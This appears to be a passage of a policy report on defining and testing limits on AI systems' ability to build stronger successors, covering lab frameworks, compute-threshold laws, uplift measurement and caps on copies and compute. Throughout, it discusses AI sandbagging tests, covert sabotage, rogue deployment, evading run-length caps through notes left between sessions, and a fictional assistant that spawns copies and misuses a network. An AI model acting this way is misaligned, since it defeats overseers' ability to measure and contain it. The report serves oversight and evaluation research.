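According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That range includes 2, so even a year of scores couldn't settle whether a threshold of 2 had been reached. Someone also has to work out how much of the change came from AI and how much from hiring, chips or a lucky discovery, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning on this.

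Delay matters more as research gets faster. OpenAI's example of its Critical pace is a new generation of models every four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three generations of successors before the measure confirmed that it had crossed the line.

Anthropic's wording, "observes or expects", partly addresses this because it lets the company act on a forecast, as it did in November. But the forecast is a judgement the company makes about itself.

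A measure of the company's progress can also miss a successor altogether. If a few instances secretly trained an optimizer on rented chips, the company's own models would improve no faster than before, so the index would not detect it. Testing beforehand whether a group of instances could do this might give a warning.

### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model, because officials can check it without running any tests. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its stricter duties apply only if the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in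 annual revenue.

Neither the EU act nor SB 53 sets a limit on AI-driven AI research. The EU act comes closest in its introductory text, which mentions models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the causes it lists include a model that evades its developer's control. It also requires large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, on their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement is useful for the successor problem because it covers models that the developer has not released.

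Both laws largely leave it to companies to define dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU act and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the act, asks signatories to define their own risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities.

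The Code covers several parts of a budget. Signatories have to consider a model's access to tools and computing power, how well it runs in parallel, and how closely people oversee it. They also have to give evaluators enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. The Code doesn't specify how many copies or hours are enough.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit these legal requirements. It has risk tiers for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, which match the four risks that the EU Code singles out. It has no separate tier for self-improvement, which has its own category in OpenAI's voluntary framework. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

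The table compares the texts. Its last column includes only what is part of the threshold for AI research or, for the laws, part of the rule that determines which models they apply to.

| Rule | What the limit applies to | Copies, running time or human help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | The work of its entire research staff | Up to five times the staff's cost, with no human researchers |
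| Anthropic, acceleration | The overall rate of AI progress | No figures |
| OpenAI, High | A model's effect on OpenAI's researchers | The equivalent of one assistant per researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | A research-scientist agent, or the time a new generation takes | The faster pace has to last several months |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The work of any one AI research team at Google | About the same cost as the team |
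| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The rate of AI progress | No figures |
| EU AI Act | The training compute of one model | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each developer defines for its model | Developers consider them, but there are no figures |
| California's SB 53 | The training compute of one model, with a revenue test for large developers | None |

A threshold on training compute stays the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or 10,000. Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training compute was a fair guide to what a system could do when developers improved their systems mainly by training bigger models. If they instead improve them by spending more computation on running a model, a system can gain dangerous abilities while its training compute remains below the threshold.

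A rule based on training compute could cover a strong model but exempt a weaker one that can outperform it when run in teams. Wang and colleagues built teams from a model with 27 billion parameters, and on some tasks these teams beat a much stronger model at equal cost. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model of that size trained on, say, 30 trillion tokens would need about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or half the EU's threshold.

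Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before training a model, and it is hard to disguise, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. They should not use it to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under the EU act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its autonomy, tools, scalability and number of users.

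This defence works as long as the most dangerous systems are also among the most heavily trained, and so far they mostly have been. Ord's argument is stronger against the idea that a model below the threshold is safe. Adding the compute used to run a model to the threshold would be awkward, because a developer knows how much compute it used in training but not how many copies its customers will run next year.

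### Regulating the developer

If no property of a model captures what people do with it, a law could apply to the developer instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing regulation on features of the developer, such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank and not just its individual products.

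They argue partly that thresholds for models go out of date as methods change, and partly that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, including how well it protects its models from theft and what it does with models it has not released. A law that regulates companies would cover an AI company's internal research, where tens of thousands of instances may work alongside staff, using the company's chips, to develop the next model. Regulators would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

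A small company could build something dangerous while staying below a spending threshold. As AI software gets more efficient, a given level of ability costs less to reach, so the threshold may miss developers that would have been over it a few years earlier. Smaller companies would usually reach that level after the big ones, which gives regulators some time to respond, but only if they learn from the big ones. A company could also split itself up to stay below the threshold, so SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

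Spending limits can also cover companies that pose little danger. A company might spend heavily on AI for advertising and never come close to building a strong optimizer. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its stricter duties only to developers that have both a model trained with a large amount of compute and high revenue.

Two other weaknesses of regulating companies matter more for capability limits. First, the people and AI copies working towards one result may belong to different companies. Second, deciding which companies to regulate does not determine what their systems must be unable to do. A regulator who supervises a whole company still has to choose a task and a budget when assessing whether its AI could build a successor.

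METR has tried assessing whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, to assess the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without the company's authorization. METR's June progress report (2026) lists the evidence, which included public information about what AI does in practice and eight open-ended challenges, among them hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight. METR came to regard periodic assessments of companies as more promising than checks on single models at release. Such an assessment covers set dates and a real group of agents, so it is closer to a stated budget than most of the thresholds are, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

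### METR's review of an argument from inability

Anthropic's policy lets developers argue that an AI system is safe because it is too weak. The relevant threshold covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly, such as agents that help train their own successors. For these systems, developers should make a strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first be simple and rely heavily on the systems' limited capabilities, as long as the risk is only plausible.

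Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case with such a limit, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Its other claims concern the models' goals and the safeguards that would catch misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had removed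 from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In this case, most of the protection came from the capability limit, and METR doubted the protections that would remain if that limit failed. The reviewers ran no tests of their own and worked only from Anthropic's internal report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

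The limit in the review published on October 20 concerned the models Anthropic had in July, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model known as Model 2. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. A conclusion that depends on models' limited capabilities has to be reached again for each of these newer models.

Anthropic's first claim is about its models and doesn't specify a number of instances, a running time or an amount of human help. The rest of the report covers the company's internal use of its models, so the implied budget is whatever Anthropic was running that summer, including the roughly 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform. An instance that cannot hide a large act of sabotage might still contribute to sabotage spread over many small acts. Anthropic considers one such case, which it calls diffuse sandbagging, where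 models deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks. For that case, it relies on mitigation rather than on a claim that the models are incapable of it.

An implied budget can also grow without anyone releasing a new model. If Anthropic had doubled the number of agents between July and October, or given them longer tasks and more access, the July claim would have covered a different aggregate even though the model's weights were the same.

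## How should a capability limit be stated and tested?

To make a claim like Anthropic's definite, an evaluator has to choose the unit the claim is about. The table compares five candidates by whether each includes everything that could produce a strong successor, whether anyone can measure its capabilities, whether anyone can keep it within its bounds, and whether a claim about it stays true when computing gets cheaper or scaffolds improve.

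| Unit | Covers the danger? | Measurable? | Enforceable? | Stays true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, at every budget | No, nobody can test every budget | Nothing to enforce, unless someone retrains the model | Yes, if it was ever true |
| One instance with a fixed budget | No | Yes, cheaply | Only if the instance can't start others | Until the scaffold improves |
| A deployment (model, scaffold, tools and budget) | Only for that operator's use | Yes | Yes, by the operator | Until the operator changes it |
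| All instances an actor can run | All except human help | Partly, since the largest budgets are too expensive to test | By whoever controls the chips | No, the same money buys more each year |
| Those instances with people | Yes | Barely, since results depend on the people | Hardly, since nobody can ration advice | It is false already |

Safety researchers have usually stated capability limits as claims about a model's weights. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, describes an inability argument as one that would hold even if the developer published the system and removed every restriction. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to hacking. Such a claim would be ideal for the successor problem because nobody would have to enforce a budget. But it would have to hold for every possible budget, and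 any test covers only a few.

A limit on what one instance can do is the easiest to test but the least useful. The forum post *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, by an employee of the European AI Office writing in a personal capacity, describes hypothetical AI instances about as clever as the author's cleverest friends. Each instance would be safe to study, because those friends couldn't get past a big company's security by themselves. But billions of them running at 100 times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war. The author was arguing that a superintelligence need not kill everyone. A commenter replied that a civilization of such systems might build a far more powerful and badly misaligned AI, which would be a large-scale case of the successor problem.

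Operators know their own deployments well, but agents from several deployments can work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, another analyses them, and a fourth assigns the work and assembles a financial report that none of them could have written alone. If a different company ran each agent, each could truthfully say that its own deployment can't produce the report, yet the four agents together still could.

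A limit that covers all the instances an actor can run avoids this problem if one actor runs them all. But whenever the model gets cheaper to run, the limit has to cover more instances, as with Anthropic's cost ceiling.

### The regress

A claim about a wider unit rules out more, which makes it safer to rely on if true but less likely to be true. Once the unit includes people, the claim is already false. Engineers build stronger optimizers every year, and they built the first language models without help from language models. An aggregate of those engineers and a pocket calculator can build a strong optimizer, so no system is weak enough to pass by this standard.

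Leaving people out avoids that absurdity but doesn't account for an expert who supplies the one missing skill. In the five-skill example, such an expert raised the chance of success from under 1% to 59%.

Tomašev and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask whether a group of limited agents could amount to an AGI. They concede that human participation arguably makes the idea trivial, so they consider how much the people decide. If the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and people do only narrow or physical tasks, the group still counts as an AGI in a weaker sense. That is a reasonable way to define an AGI, but a capability limit can't depend on it, because a group in which engineers set half of the objectives would fall outside the definition and could still build the same successor.

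### Counting what the system adds

A better approach is to subtract what the people would achieve without the system. Evaluators call the difference uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. The pocket calculator then passes, because the engineers do about as well without it, but a system that supplies a skill they lack does not.

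*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures uplift as a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone. An infinite ratio indicates a new capability, something nobody in the group could do before. The ratio is good for noticing such changes but poor for judging their size, so a limit on risk should use the difference between the two instead. A system that raises the chance of a successor from one in a million to one in 10,000 has a ratio of 100 but adds about 0.01 percentage points, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% has a ratio of 1.8 and adds 40 points.

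The expected harm from misuse depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm that AI adds as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success, minus the same product without AI. By this measure, a system that leads ten times as many people to try adds as much expected harm as one that makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed.

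A limit on how much a system raises a group's chance of success needs a deadline to cover the strongest groups. A leading AI company will sooner or later build a stronger optimizer with or without the system, so the difference in its chance of eventual success is close to zero. But if the company would need twelve months by itself and four with the system, the system raises its chance of finishing within six months from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

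The baseline should be what the same people would do without the system, given what they know and want, rather than what they could do. Suppose ten engineers could build a strong optimizer but don't want to. A system could get them to build it anyway by splitting the job into ten requests that look harmless. It would add nothing to their skill, but the optimizer would not be built without it.

Other AI systems complicate the baseline further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company whose threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools, and criticizes it for never defining "material". The word "tools" is just as much of a problem if it includes rival models. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. If one withdrew its model, people would switch to another, so each company can truthfully claim that its model adds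 nothing, even though withdrawing all ten would make a great difference.

Fixing the baseline at a date, or at people with no AI at all, prevents this. Anterola and colleagues similarly fix the baseline for automated AI research, where they consider it infeasible to model each path to harm. They propose a threshold of five times a company's rate of progress over a set past period, sustained for at least three months. If that period moved forward every year, steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never cross the threshold. By their calculation, Anthropic's models improved by 43.6 points a year in the months up to Claude Mythos Preview, 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4. Like any measure of overall progress, this one reflects the system's contribution only if AI caused the change.

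Direct measurement is getting harder because fewer people will work without AI. In the follow-up trial by METR (2026), 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such trials, and recommends describing in detail how people use the system. Detailed observation can reveal which skill a group lacks, but it can't quantify a small risk. As one alternative, METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would at least stop people from choosing tasks to suit the AI.

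These difficulties don't invalidate the idea of added contribution, but they mean the claim has to specify a deadline, the kind of help and a fixed baseline.

### A form for the claim

A capability limit on building successors could take this form:

An AI system with at most N instances, T hours, C compute and help of kind H has a chance below ε of building a successor above level L.

N is the largest number of instances running at once, and T is calendar time. C covers the chips that run the instances and the chips the instances use for experiments. H covers the helpers' skills, their hours, and what they know about the aim. L is a score on a test that both the system and its successors can take, and the score is set high enough to exclude weak maximizers that are only a nuisance. The claim should also include the scaffold and the date of the test.

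The same people may have some chance of success without the system. If so, ε should limit the difference between their chances with and without it. If they have almost no chance without it, their whole chance with it counts as the system's contribution.

The small probability ε applies to everything the actor does in the stated period. If it applied to each run separately, 100 runs could carry a total risk of up to 100ε. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical risk thresholds because they think nobody can yet connect test results to them reliably. Their concern is reasonable, since even a claim of "below 1%" at 95% confidence would need 299 full-scale runs without a success. In practice ε will come from a fitted curve and some judgement. Stating it still lets readers see how much a change in N or T is supposed to matter, which a phrase like "acceptably low" does not.

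In an invented example, a logistics company runs a mildly optimizing planner, built on a language model, that scores 60 on a set of planning problems. The company would count any optimizer that scores 80 as a strong successor. It wants to claim that the planner has less than a 1% chance of building one with at most 200 instances, 72 hours, 5,000 chip-hours and ten hours of answers from machine-learning engineers who don't know the aim.

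### Testing it

The evaluator first tells the planner to build the best optimizer it can, since the test measures skill rather than willingness. *Safety Cases* requires the system to fail even after fine-tuning (further training) on the test tasks. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the least demanding route to harm first. For the planner, that would be adapting a published optimizer rather than inventing a new one.

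Next the evaluator raises the budget in steps and records the results at each one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting ability as a function of compute and comparing models over the same wide range. The low end of such a curve indicates what an actor with little money could do, and the high end what a rich one could. The evaluator varies copies and run length separately and then together, because a long run by a group may achieve more than the two separate gains would suggest. These are the invented results for the planner, with up to 5,000 chip-hours available each time:

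| Set-up | Average score of the best optimizer built |
|---|---|
| Engineers alone, 10 hours | 35 |
| 1 instance, 8 hours | 31 |
| 1 instance, 72 hours | 38 |
| 20 instances, 8 hours | 40 |
| 20 instances, 72 hours | 55 |
| 20 instances, 72 hours, with engineers' answers | 66 |

The longer run adds 7 points and the extra copies add 9, but together they add 24.

The engineers' answers add another 11. To get the most out of such help, the evaluator reads the failed runs, finds the step where most of them go wrong, and supplies experts for that step. Help with any other step could make the group look safer than it is. Anterola and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They find that AI already helps a lot with ideas, but that the whole attack depends on physical work and hands-on skill, so they would count only gains at those stages. They also warn that a bottleneck protects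 less if there is a way around it. If there are two routes past a step, with independent chances of success p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so two routes at 30% each give 51%.

The largest budgets are usually too expensive to test, so the evaluator has to fit a curve to results from smaller ones. In the example, going from 1 instance to 20 at 72 hours added 17 points, or about 13 per tenfold increase. If that trend continues and the engineers' answers still add 11 points, 200 instances will average 79. If scores across runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of reaching 80 is over 40%. The company's claim is badly wrong, even though a single instance working for eight hours fell almost ten standard deviations short of 80.

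With 20 instances, the average of 66 is 2.8 standard deviations below 80, and the chance of reaching 80 is about 0.3%. That meets the 1% limit but includes no safety margin. Suppose earlier changes to the scaffold have each raised the score by up to 5 points. Adding 5 points to the average as a margin raises the chance to 3.6%, so the claim fails. With ten instances and the same margin, the chance is about 0.5%, so the company can put ten in its claim. The engineers alone score 35, far too low to reach 80, so all of the remaining chance counts as the planner's contribution.

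The company has to repeat the test when it changes the scaffold, trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it remember more between runs. *Safety Cases* makes repeating the test a condition of the argument, since the system has to remain incapable even as it learns during use. Cheaper computing doesn't make the claim false, because N and C are fixed, but it makes exceeding them more tempting.

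### How far a curve can be trusted

When a test records only success or failure, evaluators often use far fewer than k trials per task to estimate the share of tasks that a model will solve in k attempts. A common method plots success against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the points on such a line are not independent, because they come from the same samples, and that the line may bend beyond the tested range. They instead estimate how difficulty varies across tasks, assuming it follows a standard family of curves, and spend more of the trials on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem.

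Their method still depends on the assumed family of curves. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task generally can't determine the success rate at more than n attempts, however many tasks the test includes. Suppose 90% of tasks show no success in 16 attempts. That result is consistent with every task having the same small chance of success, in which case only 0.14% of tasks would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts (0.9 to the power 1,000/16). It is also consistent with those 90% being impossible for the model, in which case the full 90% would remain unsolved.

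The full pattern of successes narrows the range, sometimes greatly. Singh and Singh used published records of 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama models to work out what a test with only 16 attempts per problem could have shown. Across four combinations of model and problem set, the top of the range for the failure rate at 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and over 2,600 times the bottom. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% for both models on competition mathematics problems, and to almost nothing on school mathematics problems. An evaluator interested in large groups therefore needs more attempts at each task, and adding more tasks is not a substitute.

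Both papers assume that every attempt starts afresh. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from its earlier tries, so their curves can't predict what a team with a shared log will do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how often rare behaviours will appear as the number of queries grows, but it doesn't cover changes in the kind of query.

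A new way of organizing agents can invalidate a curve that fitted every test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a smarter orchestrator, the software that divides work among agents, could suddenly make a network of existing agents much more capable. Claude's agents failed to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem until people gave them a better way to organize their work. An evaluator who had fitted a curve to the failed attempts would have had no data for predicting the success. Trying several scaffolds reduces this risk, and a margin based on past improvements covers ordinary progress, but neither sets an upper limit on what agents could do if organized in a way nobody has tried.

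The system may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called this hypothetical and thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By 2026 it had become a practical problem for interpreting tests. Anterola and colleagues discuss Anthropic's trials of how much its models helped people with biological protocols. The benefit rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just short of a threshold of 2, and then Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so the drop could be chance, but the newer model could also have recognized the trial and held back.

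If a model might be hiding a skill, testers usually fine-tune it on examples of success, because it has difficulty hiding the skill while training rewards its use. This requires good examples, and nobody has examples of several hundred copies building a strong optimizer together. Comparing copies doesn't help much either, since copies with the same weights would probably hold back in the same way.

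### Keeping the system within its budget

A limit stated for a given budget gives no protection if the system exceeds that budget. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems that can't cause serious harm from systems that could but are restricted. In its example, the argument from restrictions also assumes that nobody will modify the system or steal its weights. A capped system needs both kinds of argument, one showing that it can't build a successor within its budget and another showing that something will keep it within that budget.

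If δ is the chance that the aggregate exceeds its budget, the total chance of a successor is at most ε + δ. For the planner, ε is 0.5% after the company cuts the number of instances to ten. If the cap has a 5% chance of failing, the total is at most 5.5%, nearly all of it from the chance that the cap fails. The advantage of arguing from inability was that the argument didn't depend on what the system would choose. With a cap, the argument depends on the system's choices again, unless the system is unable to start more copies or rent more chips.

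A cap on the number of copies is the easiest to apply, because the operator's own software starts them. But ten copies can do as much work in 20 days as 200 can in one, apart from the effects of order and communication. A cap on total compute is harder to get around, because every copy uses chips for as long as it runs. However, it has to be lowered regularly as software becomes more efficient. If the same chips can run twice as many copies, a cap in chip-hours allows twice as much work.

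A cap on run length is weak unless it also limits what one session passes to the next. Ten sessions of 72 hours amount to a 30-day run if each leaves notes for its successor, and the notes may be ordinary files, comments in program code or messages that a person copies across. Deleting everything between sessions would make the cap effective but leave the system nearly useless for long projects. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* proposes switching off every simulated human after twenty subjective years, and keeping most of them under one year old, to stop their values from drifting. It still predicts that the group will make centuries of progress within years, so even a strict limit on each member does little to limit the group.

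Operators could instead cap the total work done on one project across all sessions. Someone then has to recognize when work by different actors belongs to the same project. A provider can count the instances on each account, but one person may open several accounts or use several providers.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a fictional story about this in *How to Count AIs*. An AI assistant offers to improve its user's slow internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the instance that approved the connection.

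Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate so that courts could trace the action to an owner. The register of A-corps could also help a regulator add up an owner's computing across providers. It would miss anyone who ran a model without registering, and Arbel and colleagues assume that voluntary adoption would fall short.

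Once others have a copy of the weights, the developer can no longer enforce any cap. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, nobody can unrelease stolen weights. Publishing the weights has the same effect. Anterola and colleagues allow for more harm from open weights than from a public service because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into their own tools. For such a model, N and C have to be the largest budget any actor could assemble while the weights remain useful. If the company in the example published its planner, a limit of ten instances would be almost useless for judging the risk.

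### Which copies count together?

Adding up a budget may seem to require deciding whether copies that share weights are one agent or many, and philosophers disagree about this. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several candidates for the individual, including the model, the hardware running it, and the "virtual instance", which is the model as it takes part in one conversation. Hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations. They prefer the virtual instance to the other existing candidates, but they propose two more based on the personas that models adopt, and they accept that there may be no single right answer. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which is about moral protection, counts every running instance separately, though it accepts that instances that share information might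 form a larger whole.

Arbel and colleagues think the law should count AI agents by their goals. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty from misbehaving. If both are content as long as either succeeds, the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. On this view, seventeen copies of a model could count as one agent or seventeen, depending on their goals.

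A capability limit can be set without deciding what counts as one agent, because it counts contributions to a result. Two copies belong in the same budget if the work of one reaches the other, whether or not they share a mind or a goal. Copies that never exchange anything still count together if somebody keeps the better of their results. A cloud company that rents out chips also contributes, although nobody would call it part of the agent.

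Shared goals affect whether a cap will hold, since copies with the same goal have more reason to get around it by passing work to each other. How a model thinks of itself may matter too. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to regard "I" as their weights, one instance, a family of models, a goal or a preference, to see whether this changes their behaviour. A model that regards every copy as itself might see leaving a note for the next session as continuing its own work. Operators who rely on a run-length limit should therefore check what sessions leave for each other.
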